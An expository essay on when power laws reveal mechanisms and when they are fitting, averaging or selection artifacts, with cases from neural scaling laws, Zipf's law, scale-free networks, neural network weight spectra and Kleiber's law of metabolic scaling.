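# When power laws in deep learning reveal mechanisms and when they are artifacts

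## What a power law is and what it takes to infer a cause from one

A power law is a relation between two quantities in which multiplying one by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. It appears as a straight line on a graph with two logarithmic axes, where equal distances represent equal ratios. In deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, researchers have found that a network's error approximately follows a power law, falling as the network, its training data and its computing budget grow.

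Engineers use these lines to forecast. Before paying for a large training run, they do several small ones, fit a line to the results, and extend it to predict the large run's error. Theorists use the slope of the same line to try to infer what causes it and how networks learn. A forecast will be right if the line continues as far as the large run, even if nobody knows why the line exists. It is easy to mistake a good record of forecasts for an understanding of the cause, and the mistake matters most when the forecast concerns something nobody has yet observed, such as a future model's ability to do harm.

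### Exponents, coefficients and distributions

A power law is y = a·x^k, where k is the exponent and a is the coefficient. Taking logarithms gives log y = log a + k·log x, so log y plotted against log x is a straight line. The exponent is its slope, and the coefficient sets its height. With a = 100 and k = −0.5, y is 100 at x = 1, 10 at x = 100, and 1 at x = 10,000. Doubling the coefficient gives 200, 20 and 2, which is a parallel line higher up. Keeping a = 100 and changing the exponent to −0.25 gives 100, about 32 and 10, which is a flatter line.

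Papers on falling curves usually drop the minus sign, so they report an exponent of −0.5 as 0.5. The smaller the exponent, the more of the resource it takes to reduce the error. Halving an error that falls with exponent α takes 2^(1/α) times as much of the resource (Zhao and Ren, 2026, *Foundations of the Scaling Law*). That is four times as much at an exponent of 0.5 and 1,024 times as much at 0.1.

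A curve's local exponent is its slope at a given point on logarithmic axes. Any smooth curve has a local exponent at every point, but the exponent is constant only in a pure power law. Real learning curves keep a constant slope only over a middle range of dataset sizes. With very little data, a network does no better than a best guess, and with enough data, the error levels off at a floor.

Power-law relations are easy to confuse with power-law distributions. A relation links two measured quantities, such as a model's error and its computing budget, or an animal's metabolic rate and its body mass (Kleiber's law). A distribution describes how often each value of a single quantity occurs. Word frequencies are an example, since a few words are very common and many are rare. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) defines such a distribution as a probability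 proportional to x^−α, usually only above some minimum value of x. Some theories hold that a power-law distribution in the training data causes the power-law relation in the error. That claim needs its own evidence, because the shared name does not establish a causal link.

### Loss and the formula for it

A language model is trained to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next, which is 0 for a probability of 1, about 0.69 for one half, and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. The average penalty is called the loss, or cross-entropy. It cannot reach zero on ordinary text because a sentence can continue in more than one way, so even a perfect predictor could not always give the next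 token a probability of 1. The loss of a perfect predictor is called the irreducible loss, E.

Three quantities measure scale. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network; D is the number of training tokens; and C is the training compute in floating-point operations, the elementary sums a computer performs. For a standard network that goes through its data once, C is roughly 6·N·D. After training more than 400 models, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, proposed the formula

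L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here A/N^α is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training it for a limited time on a limited sample. According to *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), this form is still the basis for applying scaling laws to language model training.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted the formula to data they recovered from a published chart and obtained E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. With D held at 1.4 trillion tokens, these values give the following losses.

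| Parameters (N) | Loss due to limited size | Total loss | Local exponent of total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.90 | 2.79 | 0.112 |
| 700 million | 0.40 | 2.30 | 0.061 |
| 7 billion | 0.18 | 2.07 | 0.030 |
| 70 billion | 0.08 | 1.97 | 0.014 |

The second column is a pure power law with exponent 0.3478, and each tenfold increase in N multiplies it by 0.45. The total loss is not a power law. Its local exponent shrinks by a factor of eight across the table, because a growing share of the total is a constant that N does not affect. A straight line fitted to the total therefore gives an exponent that is too small and depends on the range of N used. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, report that leaving out the irreducible loss can easily understate exponents by more than a factor of two. They also doubt the two-variable formula, which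 often fitted much worse than other methods in their experiments and, in their view, lacks theoretical support.

### Three ways to produce a misleading pattern

An artifact is a pattern that comes from fitting, measuring, averaging or selecting, and not from the process to which people credit it.

Fitting is the most familiar source of artifacts. Clauset and colleagues generated 10,000 numbers from a distribution with an exponent of 2.5, then fitted a straight line to the histogram on logarithmic axes, as researchers had done since the nineteenth century. The line gave an exponent of about 1.5 for whole numbers and as little as 1.19 for continuous ones. Maximum likelihood gave 2.49 and 2.50. But maximum likelihood also returns a best-fitting exponent for data that follow no power law, so a precise exponent is not evidence that the law holds.

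In neural scaling, Besiroglu and colleagues found that the program used to fit the original loss formula had stopped before it reached the best fit. It gave an exponent for data of 0.285, while their own fit gives 0.366. Halving the data-limited part of the loss takes about eleven times as many tokens with the lower exponent, but fewer than seven times as many with the higher one. A theorist trying to explain 0.285 would have been explaining the effect of an optimizer setting.

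The measuring scale can also create a pattern. Suppose a pupil's marks rise by three points a year, but the school records only passes and fails. The record shows years of failure and then a sudden success, even though the pupil improved steadily. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, makes the same point about language models, whose loss can fall smoothly while a score based on a threshold jumps. This argument is one side of the dispute over emergent abilities.

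Averaging can turn one kind of curve into another. Psychologists long described human learning as a power law of practice. *On the time course of short-term forgetting* reports that Heathcote and colleagues examined 475 individual learners in 24 experiments and found that an exponential curve, which closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap with each trial, fitted better than a power law in more than 80 percent of cases. The power law was largely a product of averaging. Quick learners finish improving early, so the later part of the average curve mostly reflects slow learners, and the average slows down in a way that no single learner does. Averages can also hide breaks. *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves* (Donner and Hardy, 2015) analyzed 25,280 individual curves and found that several joined power laws fitted them better than a single one, typically with a brief drop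 in performance at each join.

Selection works similarly, through what gets into the data. *The Future of Power Law Research* (Mitzenmacher, 2005) describes internet maps made by tracing the routes of data packets from a few starting points. These maps show a power law in the number of links per machine. Lakhina and colleagues showed that the method would find one even in a random network where every machine has the same number of links, because the number of links it finds at a machine depends on how close the machine is to a starting point. The maps were therefore poor evidence that the internet has a power law, though it might still have one.

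A power law made by averaging can be real. The loss of a language model is itself an average over very many tokens, and the summing may be what causes its power law. Zhao and Ren give a simple model in which a text contains many separate features to learn, ranked from common to rare. The feature of rank r appears with probability proportional to r^−ζ, and until the network has seen it once, it adds an amount proportional to r^−β to the loss. The chance that any one feature is still unseen falls exponentially as D grows, but the sum over all features falls as a power law with exponent (β − 1)/ζ. For example, β = 1.5 and ζ = 1.25 give an exponent of 0.4. The total loss in this model therefore follows a power law because of the summing, although no single feature's contribution does. The artifact in the learning experiments came from attributing to each person a power law that held only for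 the group.

### Four questions for every case

Mitzenmacher sorted research on power laws into five activities: observing them, interpreting them, modeling them, validating the models, and using the models to control a system. He complained that his colleagues had produced perhaps far too many models and done almost no work on validation or control. The same complaint applies to much work on neural networks. Four questions help to distinguish a mechanism supported by evidence from one that is merely attractive.

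1. Does the power law beat rival curves over a wide range? Over a short range almost any smooth curve looks straight. Sethna (2022), in *Power laws in physics*, warns that power laws are easy to fit but hard to measure and interpret well, and that new results may rest on data spanning only one or two factors of ten. A common rule of thumb asks for at least two factors of ten on both axes, which is demanding for neural networks: at an exponent of 0.35, a hundredfold change in the reducible loss takes nearly six factors of ten in scale. The choice of rival matters too. Barkeshli and colleagues compared their power laws with exponential curves and found the squared errors of the power laws 50 to 100 times smaller when D varied. That is a clear win, though against a fairly weak opponent, since an exponential levels off much faster than most of the alternatives.

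2. Is the exponent predicted from something measured independently? Many different mechanisms produce straight lines, so the line alone cannot choose between them. The number can, if it comes from outside the curve. In the feature model, a researcher who measured ζ and β in the text beforehand could calculate the slope and be wrong. One who picked ζ and β to match the observed slope would have tested nothing, since two free numbers can always reproduce one. Even a correct value may not single out one mechanism, because in physics quite different systems can share their exponents (universality). For realistic networks the test is still mostly out of reach. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, write that no framework can yet robustly predict the exponents from the properties of the data and the architecture, although they see recent progress.

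3. Does changing the supposed cause change the exponent as predicted? Nobody can adjust the earth's crust to test a theory of earthquake sizes, but anyone with a computer can change a training set. Barkeshli and colleagues trained small networks on random walks through an artificial graph that contained no power laws, and the loss followed a power law anyway. Power laws in the data may still set the exponent for natural language, but they cannot be a necessary condition for scaling laws in general.

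4. Does the account say where the law ends? In the feature model the power law needs an endless supply of rarer features. If the list is finite, the unseen part eventually dies away exponentially, and the rarest feature's frequency fixes the amount of data at which this begins. An account with no such limit in it is incomplete, since a real curve has to bend somewhere.

### Forecasting without a cause

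A curve can fail the last three questions and still forecast well. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, uses a standard statistical result to show why. The expected squared error of a prediction is the sum of the noise that no model removes, the squared bias from using the wrong model, and the variance from estimating the model's constants on a limited sample. Someone who wants an explanation tries to keep the bias small, but a forecaster cares only about the total. The forecaster may therefore do better with a simple, wrong model than with a correct one that has too many constants to estimate precisely from a few training runs.

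The loss formula has a record of this sort. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their curves to models of up to about 16 billion parameters. They predicted that the computation used to train Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters, would produce a better model if it were used to train a smaller one on more text. They then trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, and it outperformed Gopher on a large range of tests. They didn't need to know why α and β have the values they do to make this prediction. Simon and colleagues point out that the laws of Kepler, Boyle and Ohm were also empirical regularities before anyone could derive them.

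A good fit doesn't show whether a power law continues beyond the fitted range. Suppose two bodies of text follow the feature model, one with an endless list of features and the other with a finite list. As long as the training runs are too small to reach the end of the finite list, the two loss curves differ only by a constant, which the fitted value of E absorbs. The fits are then equally good and have the same exponent, with the same error bars. In runs large enough to reach the end of the finite list, the loss on that text levels off above the forecast, while the forecast for the other text still holds.

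Error bars do not help here, because they describe uncertainty only within the assumed form. Zhao and Ren show that the band around a forecast widens with distance from the pilot runs, but they calculate it assuming the power law continues. Holding back the largest runs and checking the forecast against them is a better safeguard, and a drift in the errors can reveal a bend that has already begun. Neither check can detect a break beyond the largest run. Zhao notes that a line may stay accurate over several factors of ten and then fail at a new bottleneck, for instance when good training data runs out. In the feature model, a researcher who knew how rare the last feature was could calculate the break in advance, but with only the curve would not learn of it until a run missed its forecast.

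## Power-law distributions in words, networks and neural network weights

Many different processes can produce the same power law, and the frequencies of words are the best-studied example. In a long English text, the second most common word occurs about half as often as the most common one, the third about a third as often, and so on. A word's frequency is roughly proportional to 1/r^α, where r is its rank by frequency and α is close to 1. This pattern is called Zipf's law, after the linguist George Kingsley Zipf, although according to *Zipf's, Heaps' and Taylor's Laws* the French stenographer Jean-Baptiste Estoup was perhaps the first to notice it. Some theories of neural scaling assume Zipf's law, so it matters whether anyone knows why it holds.

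### Rival explanations of Zipf's law

Zipf's own explanation was a principle of least effort, under which people choose whatever action takes the least work. A speaker would find it easiest to use a few words for everything, while a listener would prefer a separate word for every meaning. On this view, vocabulary is a compromise between the two, with a few general words used constantly and many specific ones used rarely.

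In 1955 Herbert Simon proposed a rich-get-richer process for word frequencies. Suppose that each word added to a text is new with a small probability p, and otherwise repeats a word picked at random from the text so far. A word that has occurred 20 times is then twice as likely to come next as one that has occurred 10 times. When the text is t words long, a word that has occurred k times comes next with probability (1 − p)·k/t, so its expected count grows in proportion to t^(1−p). Words that appear early usually stay ahead of later ones, and new words arrive at a steady rate, so a word's rank r is roughly proportional to the position at which it first appeared. Frequency therefore falls with rank as r^−(1−p), or r^−0.98 if one word in fifty is new.

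The psychologist George Miller showed in 1957 that a monkey typing at random would also produce words whose frequencies approximately follow a power law. Suppose the keyboard has M letters and a space bar, and the monkey is equally likely to hit any key.

- A particular word of L letters has probability 1/(M+1)^(L+1), because the monkey must hit L correct letters and then the space. Each extra letter makes a word M + 1 times rarer.
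- There are M^L possible words of L letters, so each extra letter makes words M times more numerous. The rank r of a word with L letters is therefore roughly proportional to M^L, and L is approximately ln r / ln M plus a constant.
- Putting this value of L into the first expression gives a frequency proportional to r^(−ln(M+1)/ln M).

The power is −1.01 for an alphabet of 26 letters and −1.58 for an alphabet of two. It approaches −1 as the alphabet grows, because M and M + 1 become nearly equal. The calculation doesn't depend on meaning, grammar or communication. It does smooth over steps in the frequencies, since all 26 one-letter words have the same frequency and all 676 two-letter words have a frequency 27 times lower.

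*Entropy Estimation Using a Linguistic Zipf–Mandelbrot–Li Model for Natural Sequences* describes Howes's 1968 objection that under Miller's argument, words rank strictly by length, which is not true of real languages. In *Random Texts Do Not Exhibit the Real Zipf's Law-Like Rank Distribution*, Ferrer-i-Cancho and Elvevåg (2010) compared random texts with real ones using three statistical tests and found them inconsistent, even when the settings of the random typing came from the real text it was supposed to match.

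This counts against random typing as an account of language, but it does not show which of the other accounts is right. Piantadosi (2014), in *Zipf's word frequency law in natural language*, reviewed many of them and concluded that none straightforwardly explains all the basic facts about word frequencies or has independent support for its assumptions. So many different assumptions lead to the law that deriving it is very weak evidence for any of them. Researchers would have to test the assumptions themselves, or predict something other than the law. An account should also explain the link between frequency and meaning. Piantadosi cites a comparison by Calude and Pagel of 17 languages from six families, in which words for the same meanings tended to have related frequencies. Neither random typing nor the basic form of Simon's process gives a reason to expect this. Lestrade (2017), in *Unzipping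 Zipf's law*, does start from separately established features of language. In Lestrade's simulation, Zipf's law emerged when word classes differed in size and words differed in how specific their meanings were, but neither difference produced it alone.

Piantadosi also found that the usual way of plotting the law makes it look simpler than it is. Researchers normally take a word's frequency and rank from the same text, so a word that is overrepresented by chance gets both a higher frequency and a higher rank. Even if all words were equally likely, the plot would slope downward. To avoid this, Piantadosi randomly divided a large collection of American English into two halves and took the ranks from one and the frequencies from the other. A slightly modified Zipf's law still accounted for most of the variation, but the remaining errors formed regular waves, even among the most common words.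 Zipf's law is therefore a good approximation to a more complicated curve, and a theory that predicts an exactly straight line does not match the data.

### Zipf's law from a hidden variable

Zipf's law also appears outside language. When biologists record many neurons at once and rank the patterns of firing and silence by how often each occurs, the frequency of the pattern with rank r is often roughly proportional to 1/r. Mora and Bialek argued in *Are biological systems poised at criticality?* (2010) that Zipf's law is, in a precise sense, a signature of a critical point, where a system is on the verge of changing phase. If so, evolution or self-organization may have brought these systems to that point.

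*Zipf's law and criticality in multivariate data without fine-tuning* (Schwab, Nemenman and Mehta, 2013) gives a more ordinary explanation: something that the experimenter did not record was varying. Suppose 100 neurons do not influence one another and all fire with the same probability. That probability depends on what the animal is looking at, and over the experiment it takes every value between 0 and 1 equally often. Every total from 0 to 100 firing neurons then has the same probability, 1/101. Only one pattern has no neurons firing, but 100 patterns have one and about 17 trillion have ten. Patterns with the same total are equally likely, so a pattern's probability is inversely proportional to the number of patterns with its total. On a logarithmic scale, that number is close to the pattern's frequency rank, r. Frequency is therefore roughly proportional to 1/r, without interactions between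 neurons or fine-tuning.

The mechanism requires many units and a hidden variable that varies widely. In calculations for 100 units, Schwab and colleagues obtained Zipf's law when the hidden variable's standard deviation was 1 or 100, but not when it was 0.1. Simulations of 200 nonidentical units gave a slope of −1.012, and adding random interactions between the units gave −1.011. They also found that the recorded firing patterns of a motion-sensitive blowfly neuron came close to Zipf's law. So did those of a simulated neuron that fired at random, at a rate set by the same moving image, and could not fire again for about two milliseconds after each spike.

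An experimenter could test this explanation. If the hidden variable is a visual stimulus, reducing its range should make the law disappear. The critical-point explanation has a further difficulty, at least in its simplest form. *Extrinsic vs Intrinsic Criticality in Systems with Many Components* (2023) finds that in a mean-field model, where every unit interacts with all the others, the fluctuations at the critical point are too small to produce an observable Zipf's law.

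### Testing for a power law

All these explanations apply only if there is a power law to explain. For distributions, the standard check is the four-step procedure of Clauset and colleagues.

1. Choose the cutoff. Most data follow a power law only above some minimum value, x_min. For each possible cutoff, fit a power law to the values above it and find the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the data and the fit. Keep the cutoff that gives the smallest gap.
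2. Fit the exponent by maximum likelihood. For continuous data the estimate is 1 + n / Σ ln(x_i/x_min), where the sum runs over the n values above the cutoff. The standard error is approximately the estimate minus 1, divided by √n.
3. Test the fit. Generate about 2,500 artificial data sets that follow the fitted power law above the cutoff, and repeat the first two steps on each. The p-value is the fraction of them with a larger gap than the real data. If it is 0.1 or less, reject the power law.
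4. Compare the power law with other distributions. Calculate how probable the data are under each, and check whether the difference is larger than chance would produce.

The most troublesome alternative to a power law is the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of a quantity follows a bell curve. Multiplying many independent random factors produces a log-normal, so it requires no special mechanism. On logarithmic axes its density is a parabola, and a wide enough parabola looks straight. The local exponent changes by 2.3/σ² for each factor of ten in x, where σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of x. When σ = 4, the change is only 0.14, which would be hard to see in a noisy tail.

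Clauset and colleagues applied the procedure to 24 data sets that other researchers had described as power laws. Seventeen passed the third step. The seven that failed included earthquake intensities, forest fires and the wealth of the richest Americans. Most of those that passed were also compatible with a log-normal. Clauset and colleagues considered the evidence for a power law truly convincing only for the word counts in *Moby Dick*, which had a distribution exponent of 1.95. (A rank exponent of α corresponds to a distribution exponent of 1 + 1/α, so Zipf's law implies about 2.) Even for those counts, the direct comparison with the log-normal was inconclusive. A larger test of language gave mixed results. In *Large-Scale Analysis of Zipf's Law in English Texts*, Moreno-Sánchez, Font-Clos and Corral (2016) fitted three versions of Zipf's law to more than 30,000 books and found that one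 version fitted over 40 percent of them across the whole range of frequencies.

Passing the test means little when there are few data. In trials with samples of 100 or fewer, Clauset and colleagues could not reject the power law even when they had drawn the numbers from a log-normal or exponential distribution. They also warn that two distributions that agree over the observed range can give enormously different estimates of how often larger events will occur. This difference matters for estimating the chance of an unprecedented earthquake, though not for summarizing the data.

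Statistical tests also don't identify the cause of a power law. In a 2012 article in *Science*, Michael Stumpf and Mason Porter set out the rule of thumb about two factors of ten and also asked for an independently supported mechanism. They doubted that even this would usually be enough, writing in a passage Piantadosi quotes that genuinely new insights from a well-established power law are very rare.

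### The dispute over scale-free networks

Networks became the largest test of this standard. The degree of a node is the number of links it has, and a network is scale-free if the fraction of nodes with degree k is proportional to k^−α. In 1999 Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert reported such distributions in three very different networks. They explained these distributions by preferential attachment, in which new nodes tend to link to nodes that already have many links. This is Simon's process with links in place of words. Within a few years researchers had reported scale-free networks in many fields, often because a plot on logarithmic axes looked straight.

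Broido and Clauset (2019), in *Scale-free networks are rare*, applied the four-step procedure to 928 networks from biology, technology, transport, social life and information systems. Many of the data sets yield more than one simple network, for example because links have a direction. A data set belongs to a category in the table if at least half of its simple networks meet the requirements, except in the strongest category, where nearly all of them must.

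| Category | Requirement | Share of networks |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest | As for strong, in nearly every version | 4% |
| Strong | As for weak and super-weak, with an exponent between 2 and 3 | 10% |
| Weak | As for weakest, with at least 50 nodes in the tail | 19% |
| Weakest | The test does not reject a power law | 29% |
| Super-weak | No rival fits significantly better, even if the power law fits badly | 46% |
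| Not scale-free | Neither weakest nor super-weak | 49% |

The categories overlap, so the shares add up to more than 100 percent. The log-normal fitted significantly better than the power law in 48 percent of networks and significantly worse in 12 percent; in the rest, neither fitted significantly better. The strong category included 28 percent of technological networks but no social networks. Fungal growth networks, which nobody would expect to be scale-free, make up 28 percent of the collection. Leaving them out raises the share in the weakest category to 40 percent, but the share in the strongest only to 5 percent.

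The main reply was that no real network should be expected to follow a pure power law. Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018), in *Scale-Free Networks Well Done*, compare the requirement to expecting Newton's laws to give perfect results on an earth with friction. Even the standard model of preferential attachment does not produce a pure power law. In that model, the fraction of nodes with degree k is proportional to 1/[k(k+1)(k+2)], so the local exponent is about 2.7 at k = 10 and approaches 3 only as k grows. Broido and Clauset's cutoff removes much of this departure by discarding the nodes with few links, but it cannot remove a factor that keeps changing slowly at every degree, such as a logarithm.

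Voitalov and colleagues count a distribution as a power law if it equals k^−α multiplied by any slowly varying function. Under this looser definition, 49 percent of the undirected networks in their own collection qualified. They acknowledge that no hypothesis test can confirm or reject a power law defined this way. A slowly varying function can take any shape up to any finite degree, so every finite network is compatible both with a distribution that eventually becomes a power law and with one that never does. They check whether several estimators all give an exponent below a threshold that they call completely arbitrary.

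Serafino, Cimini and colleagues (2019) gave a different reply in *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects*. A node cannot have more links than there are other nodes, so even a truly scale-free network must depart from the power law at high degrees. If size alone causes this departure, it should shift predictably as the network shrinks. They randomly sampled a quarter, a half and three-quarters of each network's nodes, rescaled the axes, and checked whether the degree distributions fell on a single curve (data collapse). Of 185 networks, 27 percent passed strictly, another 23 percent passed weakly, and half failed. This test is more demanding than checking whether one line is straight, but the sizes compared differ by only a factor of four, and sufficiently broad log-normal distributions also pass.

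Broido and Clauset found no evidence of a power law in 49 percent of their networks, and Serafino and colleagues classed 50 percent of theirs as not scale-free, so the two results are closer than the papers' titles suggest. Voitalov and colleagues' totals depend on the kind of network and the counting rule. Among their directed networks, which have separate distributions for incoming and outgoing links, 24 percent qualified on both and 82 percent on at least one. Holme (2019), in *Rare and everywhere*, attributes much of the disagreement to two meanings of "scale-free". Some researchers use the term for a property that a network would have if it kept growing forever by the same process, and others for a property of the network as it is. The choice of meaning affects predictions. In an infinite scale-free network with an exponent below 3, a disease can spread widely however weakly it transmits,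 but any finite network has a threshold below which outbreaks stay small.

Under either meaning, the degree distribution is not good evidence for preferential attachment because, as Broido and Clauset point out, many mechanisms are compatible with the same distribution. They consider the evidence for preferential attachment strong in some networks, such as citations between scientific papers, but they want any such claim to rest on more than the distribution at one moment. In a citation network, for instance, a researcher can check directly whether new papers are more likely to cite papers that already have many citations.

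### Power laws in trained weights

The same questions arise for the weights of neural networks. Each layer contains a weight matrix, a table of numbers by which the layer multiplies its inputs. Multiplying this matrix by its transpose gives a square matrix whose eigenvalues measure how strongly the layer amplifies its input in different directions. Before training, the weights are usually independent random numbers, and the eigenvalues of a large matrix of this kind fill a limited range with a sharp upper edge (the Marchenko–Pastur law). After training, a long tail of larger eigenvalues often extends past that edge and looks roughly straight on logarithmic axes.

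Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney fitted power laws to these tails in many published networks and claimed that the exponent tracks a model's quality, with smaller exponents (heavier tails) tending to go with better models. If this holds generally, an engineer could judge a network from its weights, without any training or test data. *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney, 2025) describes the exponents as unusually strong indicators of model quality and reports that practitioners have used them to find and improve weak layers.

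One weakness of the claim is that the power-law fit is uncertain. A layer 1,000 units wide has at most 1,000 eigenvalues, and only some of them are in the tail, whereas Clauset and colleagues needed about 1,000 observations in the tail to reliably locate where it began in their trials. Hodgkinson and colleagues acknowledge that log-normals and power laws with an exponential cutoff can be indistinguishable from pure power laws in practice, and that power laws with a cutoff can describe weight matrices better. The exponent then depends partly on which curve the researcher chooses. An exponent from the wrong curve can still predict quality, so it may be a useful score, but it is poor evidence about the process that shaped the weights.

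The correlation with quality also may not mean that a lower exponent improves the model. Longer training or better data might separately lower the exponent and improve the model, in which case forcing the exponent down would not help. The work on weak layers comes closer to an experiment, but changing how a layer trains alters much more than its exponent.

Hodgkinson and colleagues begin their explanation of the heavy-tailed eigenvalues by arguing against three possible causes. Independent weights drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution would produce such eigenvalues, but the individual weights of trained networks are not heavy-tailed. Random updates on the edge of instability, another common source of power laws, would also produce heavy-tailed individual weights, at least in the form theorists have studied so far. If the network inherited its power law from correlations in the data, different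 architectures trained on the same data should have similar exponents, but they do not.

Their alternative attributes heavy tails partly to the structure of the network. They model training as a compromise between reducing the loss and staying close to the random starting point, and from this derive a probability distribution for the learned feature matrices. In ordinary random matrices, the eigenvalues repel one another, which keeps them evenly spaced. In the new model, a parameter κ controls this repulsion. More structure in the matrix means a lower κ, weaker repulsion and a heavier tail in the eigenvalue distribution, even though no individual entry is heavy-tailed. Correlations in the data and less randomness late in training also contribute. For weight matrices, the model yields a power law with an exponential cutoff.

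In three image-recognition networks, Hodgkinson and colleagues also observed that the smallest eigenvalues of a feature matrix followed a curve called the inverse gamma law. Their model produces both this curve and the tail, while independent heavy-tailed entries produce only the tail. This is the kind of additional evidence that Piantadosi asked for in the case of words, but it is weaker than a prediction made in advance, because they knew of the pattern when they proposed the model. Mahoney also co-wrote both the original claim and this explanation of it. A harder test would be to calculate κ from the architecture, data and training settings of a network that nobody had yet examined, and then compare the resulting exponent with that network's weights.

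## Metabolic rate and body mass

The best-known power law in biology is a relation, not a distribution, and links an animal's metabolic rate (the energy it uses in a given time) to its body mass. A 500-kilogram horse weighs as much as 25,000 mice of 20 grams each, but at rest it uses about as much energy as 2,000 of them.

Biologists usually compare basal metabolic rates, which they measure in resting adults that are not digesting food and are neither too cold nor too hot. Across mammals this rate rises roughly as a power of mass, and biologists have argued for decades about whether the exponent is 2/3 or 3/4. An exponent of 2/3 would be evidence that heat loss through the skin sets the rate, and 3/4 would be evidence that the branching of the blood vessels does. A precise enough measurement would reveal the cause if no two mechanisms predicted the same exponent.

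### From the surface law to Kleiber's law

The older idea, the surface law, goes back to an 1839 proposal by Sarrus and Rameaux. A resting animal loses heat mainly through its surface. If one animal is twice as long as another of the same shape and density, it has four times the surface area and eight times the mass. Since 4 = 8^(2/3), surface area grows as M^(2/3), where M is body mass. A warm-blooded animal has to replace the heat it loses, so its metabolic rate should also grow as M^(2/3). Max Rubner's measurements of dogs in 1883 supported this.

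In 1932 Max Kleiber published 13 measurements of metabolic rate in mammals with average masses from 0.15 to 679 kilograms. *Re-examination of the "3/4-law" of Metabolism* (Dodds, Rothman and Weitz, 2001) refitted them and obtained an exponent of 0.738 ± 0.016. According to *The contribution of metabolic theory to ecology* (Clarke, 2025), Kleiber later suggested rounding the exponent to 0.75 simply to make it easier to use with a slide rule. The rounded value became known as Kleiber's law before anyone had a convincing theory for it.

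Some of the later support was less independent than it looked. Samuel Brody's 1945 collection covered 67 mammals, but Dodds and colleagues found that 32 of the data points were artificial, most of them calculated by Brody from earlier empirical equations. In 1960 Hemmingsen drew a line through data for 15 mammals. Instead of calculating the best fit, he used an exponent of 0.73 because Kleiber and Brody had already established it.

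The exponents 2/3 and 3/4 are also hard to tell apart. Over a millionfold range in mass, roughly from a 3-gram shrew to a 3-tonne elephant, the ratio between their predictions changes by a factor of (10^6)^(1/12), or 3.2. If both lines pass through the middle of the data, they differ by a factor of only 1.8 at either end. By comparison, judging by the scatter that Dodds and colleagues measured, about one mammal species in twenty has a metabolic rate more than twice or less than half what is expected for its mass.

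### How a branching network gives 3/4

In 1997 Geoffrey West, James Brown and Brian Enquist proposed that the exponent comes from the network that delivers oxygen and nutrients to the body. Savage, Deeds and Fontana (2008) list the model's assumptions in *Sizing Up Allometric Scaling Theory*. In the model, each blood vessel splits into n smaller ones, from the main artery at level 0 to the capillaries at level N. The derivation has five steps.

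1. Capillaries are identical in all species, and each delivers the same amount. Metabolic rate B is therefore proportional to the number of capillaries, n^N.
2. The network fills the body. A vessel of length l supplies a region with a volume of about l³, and at every level these regions add up to the whole body. Each level has n times as many vessels as the one before, so l³ must shrink by a factor of n. The ratio of lengths from one level to the next is n^(−1/3).
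3. Branching preserves the total cross-sectional area. The heart pumps blood in pulses, and a mismatch at a branching would reflect part of each pulse and waste energy. If n vessels together have the same area as the one they came from, the ratio of their radii is n^(−1/2).
4. A vessel's volume is πr²l, so each level holds n × n^(−1) × n^(−1/3) = n^(−1/3) times as much blood as the level before it. Counting back from the capillaries, the volume grows by n^(1/3) at each level, and by n^(N/3) over the whole network. The few levels nearest the heart dominate the sum. Total blood volume is therefore roughly proportional to n^N × n^(N/3), which is the number of capillaries to the power 4/3.
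5. Blood volume is proportional to body mass. Mass is then proportional to B^(4/3), and B to M^(3/4).

An animal with 16 times the mass should have 8 times as many capillaries and 8 times the metabolic rate. The branching number n has dropped out, leaving no parameter to adjust. The model was attractive because the exponent follows from geometry and did not have to be fitted to metabolic data.

Critics disputed most of the steps. West, Brown and Enquist had derived the network's shape by minimizing the energy needed to pump blood through it. When Dodds and colleagues repeated the calculation for pulsing blood, they found that the equations contradicted one another and gave the vessel walls a negative thickness. A reasonable repair gave an exponent of 6/7. They noted that assuming the geometry outright still gives 3/4, and that real blood systems come close to a repeating pattern of this kind.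 Savage and colleagues defend the equal areas of step 3, but concede that the original paper was wrong to claim that minimizing energy also makes n the same at every level.

The first step is weaker. Not all capillaries deliver oxygen at the same time in a resting animal, so their number may depend more on the animal's maximum metabolic rate. Several studies have found an exponent of about 0.88 for that rate. Agutter and Wheatley (2004), in *Metabolic scaling*, report that capillary density is roughly constant in mammals larger than a rat. The number of capillaries would then be proportional to M, not M^(3/4). The fifth step has good support, since blood makes up about 6 to 7 percent of body volume in all mammals except aquatic ones.

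Real networks are also less regular than the model. Blood passes through fewer branchings to reach the heart muscle than to reach the foot. Savage and colleagues reply that the model describes an average network, and that its details can change without undermining the central idea that the delivery network governs metabolism. This is a fair defense, but if the details can change, so can the exponent, which makes a measured value of 3/4 weaker evidence for the idea.

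The model has a more serious problem even if all its assumptions hold. Keeping the total cross-sectional area constant at each branching saves energy only in large vessels. In small ones friction dominates, and the best ratio of radii is n^(−1/3), so the total area grows at each branching. Each level of small vessels then holds as much blood as the next, because the number of vessels, their squared radius and their length change by factors of n, n^(−2/3) and n^(−1/3), whose product is 1. In the model, every species has the same number of these levels, so together they hold a volume proportional to the number of capillaries, K. Body mass is therefore proportional to c₁K + c₂K^(4/3), where c₁ and c₂ are constants, and the second term outweighs the first only in large animals.

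Savage and colleagues showed that the model gives an exponent of exactly 3/4 only for an infinitely large animal. The local exponent is higher in smaller animals, and a straight line fitted to the model's predictions across the eight orders of magnitude in mass that mammals span has a slope of 0.81. For eleven years, both sides had mostly argued about whether the data matched an exponent that the model does not predict for real mammals.

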